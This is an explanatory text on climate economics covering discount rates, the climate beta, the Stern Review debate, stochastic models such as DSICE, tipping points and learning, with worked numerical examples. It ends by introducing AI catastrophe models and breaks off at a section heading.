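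### The climate beta

So far, the damage has been the same whether people turn out rich or poor. The climate beta, *β*, which also appears in DICE-2023's adjusted rate, allows for larger damage in richer futures. In the simplest version, it is the percentage by which damage rises when consumption is 1% higher. The proper rate for expected damage is then

*r* = *ρ* + *ηg* − ½*η*²*σ*² + *βησ*²

Uncertain growth lowers the discount rate if *β* is less than half of *η* and raises it if *β* is more than half. The table illustrates this with EPA's middle values (*ρ* of 0.2%, *η* of 1.24) and an expected loss of $100 a century from now. In the uncertain case, growth is equally likely to be 0.5% or 2.5% a year.

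| Case | Equivalent rate | Present value |
|---|---|---|
| Growth known to be 1.5% | 2.06% | $12.75 |
| Growth uncertain, damage the same either way (*β* = 0) | 1.43% | $23.87 |
| Growth uncertain, damage proportional to consumption (*β* = 1) | 2.47% | $8.50 |

A higher discount rate does not necessarily mean a lower carbon price. If damage is a fixed share of consumption, uncertain growth also raises expected damage, because compounding makes consumption very large if growth is fast. In this example, expected damage is 54% higher than if growth were known to be 1.5%. This slightly more than offsets the higher rate, so the present value of damage rises by about 3%.

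The climate beta, *β*, can be positive or negative, depending on which of two effects is stronger. Fast technological growth raises *β* because it makes people richer and increases the output exposed to warming, while an unexpectedly sensitive climate lowers it by doing more damage and making people poorer. Bilal and Stock report that in a 2018 study by Simon Dietz and colleagues, the first effect was stronger, which implies a higher discount rate for emission cuts than for a risk-free investment.

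Weitzman doubted that *β* is as high as 1. He thought modellers had made damage proportional to output mainly because the formula was convenient. Warming mostly harms what he called "outdoor" activities, such as farming and coastal recreation, along with natural landscapes. How they fare may depend little on progress in computing or medicine, which could drive most future growth.

He instead assumes that half of the benefit of emission cuts moves with the economy and half is independent of it. He discounts the first half at 7%, roughly the historical return on shares, and the second at 1%, roughly the return on safe government debt. Averaging the two discount factors over a century gives an effective rate of 1.7% a year. The arithmetic is the same as in the earlier example, but here both rates are known and apply to different parts of the benefit.

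Barrage and Nordhaus also use a *β* of 0.5 in DICE-2023, but they add half of the risk premium to the rate at every date. With Weitzman's two rates, that method would give a discount rate of 4%, and $100 of damage in a century would be worth $1.83 today instead of about $18. In Weitzman's method, part of the damage does not depend on growth, and this part dominates the present value over long periods. Adding a constant premium implies that all damage rises with consumption, though less than proportionally. The choice of method matters as much as the value of *β*, and it depends on what warming would harm.

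With Weitzman's inputs of 2, the extended Ramsey rule predicts that shares earn only 0.1 percentage points more than safe assets, but the actual gap has been about 6 points. Economists call this discrepancy the equity premium puzzle, and Bilal and Stock consider it unresolved. *β* hardly matters if the formula is right, but it matters a great deal if market returns are the better guide.

This affects GIVE too. Newell and colleagues' rule accounts for the correlation between damages and discount rates, because both depend on growth in each draw. But an *η* of 1.24 implies a much smaller reward for bearing risk than investors have received. Bilal and Stock think that discount rates based on risk-free rates, as in GIVE, probably include too small a risk premium, and that rates based on stock-market returns include too large a one. Moore and Vining (2018), however, find in a review that for public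 projects in general the adjustment for risk is usually too small to matter.

### Government schedules

France and Britain have put declining rates into their official guidance, and Arrow and colleagues describe their schedules as of 2014. France used a forward rate of 4% for the first 30 years and 2% after that, equivalent to a single rate of 2.6% over a century. Britain used 3.5% for the first 30 years and then lowered the rate in steps, equivalent to a single rate of 2% over 350 years. The British starting rate came from the Ramsey rule, with a *ρ* of 1.5%, an *η* of 1 and growth of 2%, and the steps roughly followed Newell and Pizer's random walk. British officials have used declining rates to assess the High Speed 2 railway and to budget for dismantling nuclear plants.

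The United States used constant rates, based largely on observed market rates (National Academies, 2017). Guidance from 2003 told agencies to use 3%, to reflect how people trade present for future consumption, and 7%, to reflect the pre-tax return on private capital. It also allowed a lower constant rate for projects that affect future generations. The present value of $100 of damage in a century is about $5 at 3%, about 9 cents at 7%, and $7.43 under the French schedule.

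Arrow and colleagues found the arguments for a declining rate "compelling". The group included Nordhaus, Pindyck, Tol and Weitzman, who disagree about much else in climate economics. A single schedule also has the practical advantage of applying the same rate to all benefits and costs in a given year. With a separate low rate for climate, an analysis of a fuel-economy rule can discount climate benefits at a lower rate than fuel savings in the same year.

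A fixed schedule of discount rates can also lead governments to reverse decisions. Newell and Pizer imagine a schedule that discounts at 5% for the first 100 years and at zero after that. In 2000, a government using it would give up $1 in 2150 to gain $2 in 2200, because the discount rate between those dates is zero. As time passes, more of the years between them fall within the 5% period. By about 2064 the government would want to cancel the deal, although it had learned nothing new.

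Declining rates that come from the Ramsey rule with a constant *ρ* avoid this problem if governments update them as they learn about growth, because changing a plan in response to new information is not inconsistent. In practice, updates can be rare. When Arrow and colleagues wrote, Britain's schedule had been in place since 2003.

The 2023 EPA estimate brought growth-linked discounting into US climate policy, but agencies have had few occasions to use it since the White House memo of May 2025.

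## The Stern Review dispute over discounting and risk

In 2005 the British government asked Nicholas Stern, a former chief economist of the World Bank, to review the economics of climate change. The Stern Review came out in late 2006 and concluded that strong, early action would cost far less than the damage it prevented. Most economists who had modelled the problem favoured modest emissions cuts at first and deeper ones later, and many of them attacked the Review's discount rate.

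The team expressed the damage as an immediate, permanent cut in everyone's consumption. According to *Debating Climate Economics* (Ackerman 2007), a report for the campaign group Friends of the Earth, market losses alone come to 5%, and adding harm to health and the environment raises the total to 11%. Assuming a more sensitive climate raises it to 14%, and giving extra weight to losses in poor countries could bring it to 20%. The team estimated that preventing most of this damage would cost about 1% of world output a year, and put the social cost of carbon at $85 per tonne of CO2.

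Stern set pure time preference (*ρ*) at 0.1% and the elasticity of marginal utility (*η*) at 1. Consumption per person grew by 1.3% a year on average, so the average discount rate was 1.4%. He argued that people's welfare should count equally whenever they are born, and used the 0.1% only to allow for the chance that humanity will not survive. This hazard rate implies almost a 10% chance of extinction within a century. Ackerman calls this rate arbitrary.

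### The critics' arithmetic

Weitzman reduced the dispute to two dates, the present and a century from now. As a rough guess at what most economists would accept, he set *ρ* at 2%, *η* at 2 and growth at 2%, which gives a discount rate of 6%. At that rate, a $100 loss a century from now is worth 25 cents today. At Stern's 1.4%, it is worth about $25, a hundred times as much.

He then asked whether people should give up 1% of output now to prevent a loss of 5% of output in a century. Output grows at the rate *g* while discounting shrinks its value at the rate *r*, so

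benefit / cost = 5 × *e*^(100(*g* − *r*))

Under the Ramsey rule, *r* − *g* equals *ρ* + (*η* − 1)*g*. With Stern's *η* of 1, the difference is just *ρ*, or 0.1%, however fast the economy grows, and the benefit is 4.5 times the cost. With Weitzman's values, the difference is 4% and the benefit is about a tenth of the cost.

Changing either parameter alone can reverse the result. If growth is 2%, raising only *ρ* to Weitzman's value gives a ratio of 0.68, and raising only *η* to his value gives 0.61.

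Nordhaus made a similar case with a full model. He argued that the discount rate should start at about 5%, to match market returns, and was willing to set *ρ* as high as 3% to get there. Ackerman describes how Nordhaus ran DICE with his own discounting and then with Stern's, which raised the starting carbon price from below $20 per tonne of carbon (about $5 per tonne of CO2) to $159 ($43 per tonne of CO2). The Review's figure of $85 per tonne of CO2 is twice that, so discounting accounts for about three quarters of the proportional gap. The rest comes from other differences between DICE and the Review's version of PAGE.

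Heal (2008), in *Climate Economics*, objects to using market returns to choose *ρ*, which he considers an ethical choice about how much future people matter. The Ramsey rule equates the discount rate with the return on capital only if markets are perfect and investors foresee the whole future. Heal finds these assumptions especially inappropriate for climate change, which is itself a huge market failure.

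Weitzman found another problem with market returns, which comes from the equity premium puzzle. Matching the actual gap between the returns on shares and safe assets requires an *η* of about 150, and matching the return on safe assets as well requires a *ρ* of 151% a year. Nobody defends such values, so market returns are awkward for Stern but don't support his critics' values either. Weitzman still considered Stern's values too extreme to support such strong policy advice.

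### Saving and inequality

In his comments on the Review, the economist Partha Dasgupta (2006) agreed with Stern about time preference, accepting that we should not discount the welfare of future people merely because they will live later. He objected to the *η* of 1 and, according to Ackerman, preferred a value between 2 and 4. A higher *η* gives more weight to the poor. If future people will be richer than we are, the poor are people alive today, so a concern for equality can justify doing less about climate change.

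Dasgupta also tested Stern's values against saving. Suppose all growth comes from saving a share *s* of income and investing it at a return *r*, so that consumption grows at the rate *sr*. Putting this into the Ramsey rule gives

*s* = (*r* − *ρ*) / (*ηr*)

Dasgupta notes that with a return of 4%, Stern's parameter values imply that people should save 97.5% of their income (quoted in Econlib, 2006). He compares this with actual saving in Britain, then about 15% of output (quoted in Cato Institute, 2006). Raising *η* to 3 would lower the recommended rate to 32.5%. Smith's *Stern, Climate Policy and Saving Rates* distinguishes Dasgupta's normative objection that people ought not to save so much from Weitzman's descriptive objection that people do not save that much in practice.

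The calculation behind the 97.5% figure leaves out technical progress, as the economist Brad DeLong pointed out. Dietz and Stern (2008) make the same reply in *Why economic analysis supports strong action on climate change*. If better technology will make future generations richer anyway, people have less reason to save for them. In a standard growth model with DICE's capital exponent of 0.3 and 1.3% growth from technology, Stern's values imply saving a little under 30% of output. That is still about twice the British rate, but it is not absurd, and it shows that most of the 97.5% comes from the growth model used in the calculation.

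Dietz and Stern also object to a high *η*. Suppose one person has five times the income of another. If *η* is 2, an extra dollar is worth 25 times as much to the poorer person, so taking a dollar from the richer one is an improvement even if only 5 cents reach the poorer one. They argue that few present-day policies reflect so strong a preference for redistribution, and they favour values between 1 and 1.5. This argument relies on how societies behave, which they reject as a guide to *ρ*. Their objection to a high *ρ* is ethical, since a rate of 2% counts someone born in 1972 twice as much as someone born in 2007.

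### Why a higher elasticity can raise the loss

Dietz and colleagues recalculated the Review's total with other values of *ρ* and *η*. The table shows the average loss.

| *ρ* | *η* | Baseline climate | High climate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 | 11.1% | 14.7% |
| 0.1% | 2 | 3.6% | 7.4% |
| 0.1% | 3 | 1.3% | 13.2% |
| 1.5% | 1 | 3.3% | 4.2% |
| 1.5% | 2 | 1.1% | 1.7% |
| 1.5% | 3 | 0.7% | 2.1% |

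Raising *ρ* from 0.1% to 1.5% cuts the baseline loss from 11.1% to 3.3%, mainly because it reduces the weight on the very distant future. PAGE stops in 2200, and the calculation assumes that year's percentage loss continues forever. If *η* is 1 and population is constant, the years after 2200 get about 82% of the total weight when *ρ* is 0.1%, but only 5% when *ρ* is 1.5%. This is why the Review's 11% is close to the average loss of 11.3% that PAGE projects for 2200, and far above the 2.6% it projects for 2100.

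Raising *η* always lowers the loss in the baseline scenario. In the high-climate scenario, the loss falls from 14.7% to 7.4% as *η* rises from 1 to 2, then climbs to 13.2% at 3. (Another table in the same paper has 9.2% in place of 7.4%, but the pattern is the same.)

The direction changes because *η* also measures risk aversion. An extra dollar is worth *c*^(−*η*) to someone with *c* times today's consumption, so raising *η* lowers its value to people richer than we are and raises its value to people poorer than we are.

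Suppose that without climate change people in 2200 would be 13 times as rich as today, as in the Review's growth scenario. In 999 draws out of 1,000, climate change takes 10% of their consumption, leaving them 11.7 times as rich. In the remaining draw it takes 99%, leaving them with 0.13 times today's consumption. The table shows how much an extra dollar in 2200 is worth on average, before any discounting for pure time preference.

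| *η* | From the 999 ordinary draws | From the disastrous draw | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.085 | $0.008 | $0.093 |
| 2 | $0.007 | $0.059 | $0.066 |
| 3 | $0.001 | $0.455 | $0.456 |

As *η* rises, the ordinary draws lose almost all their weight and the single disaster comes to dominate the average. The baseline scenario has no comparable rise because its draws rarely get hot enough to leave people that poor. With a *ρ* of 1.5%, the rise in the high-climate scenario is small because its disasters come after 2100.

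A higher *η* therefore does not always weaken the case for cutting emissions, though the 13.2% itself is fragile.

### How much discounting and risk each explain

Dietz and colleagues argue that the treatment of risk matters about as much as discounting. Raising *ρ* to 1.5% lowers the baseline loss by 7.8 percentage points, and replacing the random draws with a single run at the most likely inputs lowers it by 7.6. This comparison favours their argument because it changes only one of the two disputed discounting parameters and sets the inputs in the single run to their modes. A single run at the mean inputs still gives a loss of 8.0%.

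Dietz and Stern provide a fairer test, in which both discounting parameters change together.

| | Ignoring risk | Including risk |
|---|---|---|
| *ρ* of 1.5%, *η* of 2 | 0.6% | 1.1% |
| *ρ* of 0.1%, *η* of 1 | 3.5% | 10.9% |

The largest loss estimate is 18 times the smallest. Switching from the critics' discounting to Stern's multiplies the loss by about 6 if the model ignores risk and by about 10 if it includes risk. Including risk multiplies the loss by about 2 with the critics' discounting and by about 3 with Stern's. In proportional terms, discounting explains 61–79% of the gap, depending on which change is made first, and risk explains the rest. Nordhaus's rerun of DICE gave a similar share for discounting.

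The critics were therefore right that the low discount rate contributed more to the Review's result than its treatment of risk. But as Dietz and Stern argued, discounting alone does not produce the result, and the two causes strengthen each other. The worst outcomes come late, so including them changes little unless people give weight to the distant future.

Heal reports a simpler calculation that he made with Bengt Kriström. It assumes that climate change begins in 50 years and lowers income by 3.75% on average, with a 5% chance of a 25% loss. Income does not otherwise grow, so *η* measures only risk aversion. With an *η* of 2, society should pay 6.4% of its income each year to avoid climate change if the discount rate is 1%, but only 0.4% if the rate is 5%. At a discount rate of 1%, raising *η* from 1 to 6 increases the payment only from 6.1% to 8.1%. Discounting matters far more than risk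 aversion in this example, but the example contains no loss above 25%, and risk aversion has its largest effects when losses are much greater.

Strong action can also be justified without a low discount rate. Heal describes a version of DICE by Thomas Sterner and Martin Persson that treats environmental goods separately from manufactured ones. As warming damages the environment and factories produce more, environmental goods become scarcer and more valuable. Using Nordhaus's discount rate and assuming that these goods make up about 20% of consumption, Sterner and Persson found that emissions should be cut faster than Stern recommended. Nordhaus's case for slower cuts therefore depends partly on assuming that people can replace a damaged environment with other goods.

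Kenneth Arrow's defence of the Review is less convincing. According to Ackerman, Arrow used the high-climate scenario with an *η* of 2 and found that Stern's proposals passed the cost-benefit test for any *ρ* below 8.5%. In the table from Dietz and colleagues, however, a *ρ* of only 1.5% reduces the loss in this case to 1.7%, not far above the 1% cost of action. A threshold of 8.5% would require large losses to begin soon, but most of the damage in PAGE comes after 2100.

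### Insurance against catastrophe

Weitzman took a middle position. He began with uncertainty about which discount rate was right. If 1.4% and 6% are equally likely to be right, averaging the discount factors gives an effective rate of about 2% over a century, much closer to Stern's rate than to his critics'. In the two-date example, the average benefit is then about 2.3 times the cost, so the investment passes the cost-benefit test.

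His main argument was that cutting emissions is like paying an insurance premium, and that how much to pay depends mainly on the worst outcomes. He used the 2007 report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change to estimate a roughly 3% chance of more than 6°C of warming within a century. People can prepare for moderate warming by saving and investing, for example in sea walls and air conditioning, but he could not imagine what investment would compensate them for mass extinctions and a radically altered planet.

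Weitzman thought that fear of extreme outcomes drove the Review's urgent tone, but that its formal model did not properly account for them. He suspected that Stern had let this fear in "through the back door" by choosing low values for *ρ* and *η*. Stern might therefore be right for the wrong reasons. Weitzman later developed the argument about extreme outcomes into his dismal theorem.

Dietz and Stern reply that the Review did treat action as insurance. They say its most important comparison was between the cost of cutting emissions and the physical risks of not cutting them, and that they had warned readers not to take the model's totals literally. They add that the case for insurance still depends on ethical judgments, because people pay the premium decades or centuries before anyone benefits.

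PAGE's results give both sides some support. With the critics' discounting, including risk raises the loss only to 1.1%, so insurance looks barely worth buying. But if the damage exponent is fixed at 3, the loss is 13.1% even with a *ρ* of 1.5% and an *η* of 3. Almost all of that loss comes from fewer than 5% of the draws. The value of the insurance therefore depends on how likely and severe the worst outcomes are, as Weitzman argued, though he did not estimate how large the premium should be.

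He also preferred a gradually rising carbon price to Stern's immediate deep cuts in emissions. He wanted to combine it with research into early warnings of disaster and emergency measures such as reflecting sunlight away from the Earth. Governments could then decide in 10 or 20 years whether to do more.

### Disputed costs and damages

Tol and Yohe (2006) blamed the Review's high damage estimates partly on its discount rate, which they accepted was debatable. They also accused the Stern team of counting some risks twice and of assuming that societies would remain equally vulnerable for two centuries or more. According to Ackerman, the team rejected the charge of double counting.

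Economists also disputed the cost of action. Dietz and Stern estimated it at 1% of output, plus or minus 3 percentage points, but the economist John Weyant thought it could reach 10%. Dietz and Stern replied that this would require an average cost of $1,000 per tonne of CO2, far above the price of most clean technologies. But by their own calculation, cutting 40 billion tonnes a year at $100 per tonne would cost 3.6% of output, so a total of 10% would require only about $280 per tonne.

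Ackerman and colleagues, who included PAGE's developer, argued the opposite, that Stern's damage estimates were too low. In the Review's version of PAGE, climate change costs the world 2.2% of output in 2100 and the United States only 0.4%. They found these figures hard to reconcile with the Review's warnings of severe harm. They attributed the low figures to the assumption that rich countries would adapt to nearly all market losses at little cost, and to cautious guesses about discontinuities and the damage exponent.

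Their headline figure for the world in 2100 is 10.8%, the 83rd percentile of the draws with their revised guesses and no adaptation. Those draws average 6.4%. Comparing 10.8% with the Review's 2.2% exaggerates the difference, because 2.2% is an average and allows for adaptation.

Their better evidence comes from a separate study of the United States, in which Ackerman and Stanton estimated that hurricanes, lost coastal property, energy and water supply would together cost 1.8% of output by 2100. On comparable assumptions, the revised version of PAGE gave only 0.6% for all market losses in the country. This suggests that PAGE underestimated market damage in rich countries, though four sectors in one country are not enough to support a global estimate. Larger losses this century would make the case for action depend less on *ρ*, because discounting reduces the value of earlier damage less.

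## Random draws compared with planning under uncertainty

Weitzman's plan to start gradually and decide again in 10 or 20 years suits a planner who does not yet know how harmful climate change will be. Most calculations with random draws do not include such a planner. PAGE and GIVE have no planner at all, and when modellers optimise DICE separately for each draw, the planner already knows every input.

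Lemoine and Rudik (2017), in *Managing Climate Change Under Uncertainty*, point out that when policy is optimised separately for each random draw, only the modeller is uncertain. Averaging the optimised policies predicts what well-informed governments would do on average. It doesn't show what a government should do before it knows which draw is true.

### Averaging optima and optimising an average

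Suppose a planner cuts a share *x* of emissions, at a cost of *x*² trillion dollars. The remaining emissions do damage of *s*²(1 − *x*)² trillion dollars, where *s* measures how strongly the climate responds and is equally likely to be 1 or 3. If the planner knows *s*, the total cost is lowest at

*x* = *s*² / (1 + *s*²)

This gives a cut of 50% if *s* is 1 and 90% if *s* is 3, an average of 70%. A planner who has to choose without knowing *s* minimises the expected total cost instead. Since the average of 1² and 3² is 5, that cost is *x*² + 5(1 − *x*)², and the best cut is 5/6, or 83%.

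| Method | Cut in emissions | Expected total cost |
|---|---|---|
| One run at the mean *s* of 2 | 80% | $0.84 trillion |
| Average of the two informed optima | 70% | $0.94 trillion |
| One policy for both cases | 83% | $0.83 trillion |
| Learning *s* before choosing | 50% or 90% | $0.70 trillion |

Uncertainty should raise the cut from 80% to 83%, but averaging the optima gives 70%. The average is too low because it gives both cases equal weight, although a mistake costs much more in the severe case. Compared with the ideal policy for each case, a 70% cut costs an extra $0.08 trillion if *s* is 1 and an extra $0.40 trillion if *s* is 3. The two methods agree in simpler problems, such as when each tonne does a fixed amount of harm and the best cut rises in proportion to that harm.

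Crost and Traeger (2013), in *Optimal climate policy*, found this kind of error in a version of DICE with uncertain damage. The averaged policies were wrong in size, and some had the direction of uncertainty's effect on policy wrong. They could also be contradictory, with the emissions control rate pointing to one conclusion and abatement spending to the opposite one.

DICE's cost curve can produce such a contradiction. Suppose the optimal emissions cut is 50% in a run at mean inputs, but 10% or 80%, equally often, in separate draws. The average cut across the draws is only 45%, but average spending is 1.7 times as high as in the single run because abatement cost rises with the cut to the power of 2.6. Lemoine and Rudik describe the contradiction as a lower control rate with higher spending. In their abstract, Crost and Traeger describe a higher control rate with lower spending, which a cost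 curve of this shape would not normally produce.

The direction of the true effect depends on which input is uncertain. An earlier working paper, *Risk and Aversion in the Integrated Assessment of Climate Change* (Crost and Traeger, 2010), solved a simplified DICE-2007 for a planner who faces new random shocks every year. Uncertainty about the damage exponent raised the carbon price, but uncertainty about the damage coefficient lowered it slightly. The second result arises because the model divides output by 1 plus a damage term. If that term is equally likely to be 0 or 0.10, output averages 95.5% of its undamaged level, compared with 95.2% when the term is 0.05 for certain. Uncertainty about the coefficient therefore slightly reduces expected damage.

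They also found that an averaged path can combine outcomes that could not occur together in any single world. In one comparison, it had higher temperatures but lower damage than the uncertain planner's path. Even so, the averaged carbon price was surprisingly close to the uncertain planner's in the runs they compared. Averaging optima can be a fair approximation, but modellers can confirm this only by solving the harder problem of planning under uncertainty.

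### A planner who can change course

One alternative is for the planner to choose the single path of emission cuts that gives the highest average welfare across all draws. This allows for uncertainty, but the planner commits to the whole path at the start, whatever happens later. A recursive stochastic model instead uses a rule that sets each year's policy based on how the economy and climate have turned out so far.

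The rule depends on state variables, the quantities that summarise everything the planner needs to know at a given date. The planner solves

*V*ₜ(*S*) = max { *u* + *δ* E[*V*ₜ₊₁(*S*′)] }

where *S* is the current state, *S*′ is next year's state, *u* is this year's welfare and *δ* discounts one year of pure time preference. E is the average over all the shocks that might arrive during the year. *V*, the value function, gives the highest expected welfare that the planner can reach from each state. The computer starts in the final year and works backwards. Once it has *V* for one year, it can find the best choice in every possible state of the year before.

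*The Social Cost of Carbon with Economic and Climate Risk* (Cai, Judd and Lontzek, 2017) uses this method in DSICE, a model based on DICE-2007 that runs in yearly steps for 600 years. DSICE has nine state variables: capital, three stocks of carbon, two temperatures, the level of productivity, the persistent part of productivity growth, and the stage of a climate tipping process.

DSICE also separates two attitudes that standard models combine in *η*. Here *η* measures only aversion to unequal consumption over time, and a second parameter, *γ*, measures risk aversion. Economists call these Epstein–Zin preferences. Leaving out population, welfare is

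*U* = [(1 − *δ*)*c*^(1−*η*) + *δM*^(1−*η*)]^(1/(1−*η*))

*M* = [E(*U*′^(1−*γ*))]^(1/(1−*γ*))

where *c* is this year's consumption, *U*′ is next year's uncertain welfare and *M* is the certain level that the planner would find equally good. If *U*′ is equally likely to be 50 or 100, *M* is 67 when *γ* is 2 and 54 when *γ* is 10. The first equation then combines *M* with present consumption. If *γ* equals *η*, the planner makes the same choices as in a standard model.

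Cai and colleagues set *γ* at 10 and *η* at 0.67, in line with studies of financial markets, whereas DICE-2007 uses 2 for both. A low *η* lets the discount rate stay low in a growing economy, even if people strongly dislike risk.

### Growth shocks and tipping points

DSICE's first experiment has random productivity growth and no tipping points. About 78% of the persistent part of a shock carries over from one year to the next. The table shows the carbon price for 2005 per tonne of carbon, with the price per tonne of CO2 in brackets.

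| Aversion to unequal consumption (*η*) | No growth risk | Growth risk, *γ* = 2 | Growth risk, *γ* = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $37 ($10) | $39 ($11) | $60 ($16) |
| 0.67 | $94 ($26) | $86 ($23) | $61 ($17) |

With a *γ* of 10, growth risk raises the price by 62% if *η* is 2 and lowers it by 35% if *η* is 0.67. A planner this risk-averse gives the most weight to futures with slow growth. Those futures have a lower discount rate, which raises the price, and smaller damage, which lowers it. The discount rate matters more when *η* is high, and the damage matters more when *η* is low.

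Growth risk also makes the future carbon price uncertain. With the preferences usually assumed in DSICE, the median price for 2100 is $286 per tonne of carbon ($78 per tonne of CO2), and the price is between $127 and $667 ($35–182) in 80% of simulated paths. A government that set its carbon tax at this price would keep changing the tax as the economy grew faster or slower than expected.

The second experiment removes growth risk and adds a tipping point. Above a threshold temperature, each degree of warming adds about 0.35 percentage points to the yearly hazard rate of tipping. At two degrees above the threshold, the chance of tipping within 50 years is about 30%. Once tipping begins, the damage builds up in random stages over 50 years on average and ends in a permanent loss of about 2%, 5% or 8% of output. The planner learns which loss it will be only when tipping begins.

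This risk doubles the carbon price for 2005, from $94 to $188 per tonne of carbon ($26 to $51 per tonne of CO2). If *p* is the chance of tipping, expected future welfare is

(1 − *p*) × *V*(before) + *p* × *V*(after)

One more tonne reduces both values through ordinary warming. It also raises *p*, which lowers expected value by the increase in *p* times the difference between *V*(before) and *V*(after). Once tipping has happened, this second loss disappears because policy can no longer prevent the event. The carbon price therefore drops immediately, even though most of the damage is still to come.

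The doubling depends on the assumed tipping process. Holding preferences fixed, Cai and colleagues report carbon prices from $112 per tonne of carbon ($31 per tonne of CO2) for a slow process with small losses to $462 ($126) for a fast one with large losses. They took the likelihood of tipping from surveys of climate scientists. The planner treats these probabilities as known, so DSICE includes the risk of a collapse but not uncertainty about the hazard rate.

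One tipping event can make others more likely. Cai, Lenton and Lontzek (2016), in *Risk of multiple interacting tipping points should encourage rapid CO2 emission reduction*, model this interaction among the Atlantic overturning circulation, the Greenland and West Antarctic ice sheets, the Amazon rainforest and the El Niño climate pattern. Including these risks raises the initial carbon price nearly eightfold, from $15 to $116 per tonne of CO2. The best policy in their study stops emissions by mid-century and keeps warming below 1.5°C. If passing one tipping point makes the remaining ones much more likely, the price can rise abruptly instead of falling.

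The eightfold increase reflects both the tipping points and a change in preferences. In the growth experiment, lowering *η* from 2 to 0.67 multiplied the price by 2.5 even without risk. If preferences had a similar effect here, the five tipping points would account for a roughly threefold increase.

The effects of growth risk and tipping risk on the carbon price do not simply add up either. Cai reports that each raises the price above that of standard DICE, but that both together raise it no further than one alone. This is less surprising when every case uses the same preferences (an *η* of 0.67 and a *γ* of 10), because growth risk then lowers the price and tipping risk raises it, so they partly offset each other. Other risks reinforce each other. Lemoine and Rudik describe a study by Lemoine in which the interaction between uncertain warming and uncertain damage contributed to a large rise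 in the social cost of carbon. Studying risks one at a time can therefore overstate or understate their combined effect.

### Waiting for information or avoiding irreversible harm

DSICE's planner reacts to events but never learns more about climate sensitivity. The economist David Friedman argues in *Climate* that uncertainty favours delay if information improves over time, and complains that Nordhaus overlooked this. Weitzman's opposing argument is that the truth may come too late to act on.

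Extending the two-state example to two periods shows both effects. Suppose half of the emissions come now and half later, and cutting a share *y* of either half costs ½*y*² trillion dollars. A planner who never learns *s* cuts 83% of each half. If the planner will learn *s* before the second half, the best early cut is 76%, because later policy can correct for an early mistake. The later cut is 41% in the mild case and 100% in the severe one.

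Even a 100% cut is slightly too little in the severe case, because the planner can't undo earlier emissions. If the planner could remove CO2 from the air later, at the same rising cost, the best early cut would fall further, to 73%. The irreversibility of emissions therefore cancels part of the benefit of waiting. But irreversibility can also favour delay, because a society can't recover money spent on clean power plants if warming turns out to be mild.

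Lemoine and Rudik measured the effect of learning in a recursive version of DICE-2007. Their planner starts with a probability distribution for the feedbacks that determine climate sensitivity and updates it each year after observing the temperature. Natural variation obscures the signal, so learning is slow. In the simplest case, a prior variance *v* and an observation with noise variance *w* give

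new variance = 1 / (1/*v* + 1/*w*)

If *v* is 1 and *w* is 9, the first observation lowers the variance only to 0.9, and it takes nine observations to reach 0.5. The planner needs two more state variables to track the mean and variance of these beliefs.

| Climate sensitivity | Carbon price in 2005, per tonne of CO2 | Price 50 years later |
|---|---|---|
| Known | $7.80 | $23.25 |
| Uncertain, without learning | $7.87 | $23.46 |
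| Uncertain, with learning | $8.52 | $24.57 |

Uncertainty alone raises the initial carbon price by less than 1%, and expecting to learn raises it by another 8%. A planner who expects to learn emits less now to prepare for bad news, contrary to the argument for delay. One reason is that high temperatures are evidence of high climate sensitivity, so a planner who observes them expects more warming later. Another is that a warmer world is less able to cope with such news.

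Emissions also affect how fast the planner learns. A larger pulse of CO2 produces a clearer signal, which is a reason to emit more, but it also makes the planner's future beliefs more variable, which is a drawback if high sensitivity is especially harmful. In Lemoine and Rudik's results, the second effect is slightly larger.

Other models give different sizes for these effects. In *Optimally Climate Sensitive Policy under Uncertainty & Learning*, Jensen and Traeger (2013) found that uncertainty about sensitivity raised the present carbon tax by about 25%, although Lemoine and Rudik describe the effect in Jensen and Traeger's 2016 version as small. In a model by David Kelly and Zhuo Tan, uncertainty greatly reduced the best level of emissions, but the prospect of learning removed much of that reduction. The models differ in their equations and solution methods, and Lemoine and Rudik could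 not tell which differences were responsible. Future learning is therefore a weak reason to either wait or hurry, at least for climate sensitivity.

In their model of learning about tipping points, Derek Lemoine and Christian Traeger assumed that tipping happens at an unknown temperature, so reaching a new record without tipping shows that this temperature is safe. Cai and colleagues object that the climate responds slowly, so past warming may already have made a collapse likely even if none has happened yet. They therefore let tipping begin at any time while the temperature stays above the threshold.

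### The cost of solving these models

The main practical obstacle is the curse of dimensionality. If a computer evaluates the value function at ten levels of each state variable, two variables require 100 points and nine require a billion. The computer must find the best policy at each point for every year.

DSICE avoids a full grid of this kind by fitting polynomials to the value function, but its growth shocks alone require 1,729 combinations of two variables. Its largest case involved 366 billion small optimisation problems, which took almost eight hours to solve on 110,688 processor cores. Deterministic DICE runs take seconds on a desktop computer.

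Many researchers have instead simplified the climate model. The model in Crost and Traeger's working paper has no separate ocean and no delay between emissions and warming. Such simplifications can affect the carbon price as much as the uncertainty under study does.

The results are also hard to check. Lemoine and Rudik warn that a program can appear to have solved the equation when its answer is wrong. The effects of risk depend on fine details of the value function's curvature, which some approximations distort. Modellers can often compare their results with a known answer only after removing all uncertainty. DSICE matches the known answer to at least three digits in that case, but this is weaker evidence that its results with risk are accurate.

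Some researchers prefer small models that others can inspect. Bauer et al. use a branching tree with 63 points and six decisions between 2020 and 2250. At each step, the future becomes more or less vulnerable to climate damage, so the planner learns over time how severe the damage will be. The tree makes it practical to test many assumptions, though it represents time and risk coarsely. In *Pricing Climate Risk*, Jensen and Traeger offer a formula that uses a deterministic model to estimate the effect of uncertainty. When they compared it with a full recursive version of DICE, the errors were small.

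Machine learning has made larger models more practical. A neural network can replace the grid of stored values by taking the state variables as inputs and estimating the value function or the best policy. Researchers train it on states that simulated economies reach, so little computing time goes to combinations that almost never occur. Adding a state variable adds an input to the network and need not multiply the work tenfold, as it can on a grid. Researchers have also adapted a related method from finance, which simulates many random paths and uses regression to estimate future welfare.

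In their 2024 review, Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues conclude that such methods overcome many of the old computational limits, including in models with several regions and several kinds of risk. Modellers no longer have to leave out the ocean or study one shock at a time to make a model solvable. But a neural network is harder to inspect than a small tree, and its training can settle on a wrong solution. However large the model, its users still have to get the probabilities and damages of tipping from outside it.

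## How AI growth and catastrophe models treat uncertain inputs

Economists who model AI catastrophe also need probabilities from outside their models. Most give each uncertain input a single value or compare a few scenarios. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (Jones 2025) is the main exception, using Monte Carlo propagation with ten million draws. Averaging over the draws lowers its estimate of how much to spend, whereas averaging raised the estimate in PAGE.

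### Growth against the risk of extinction

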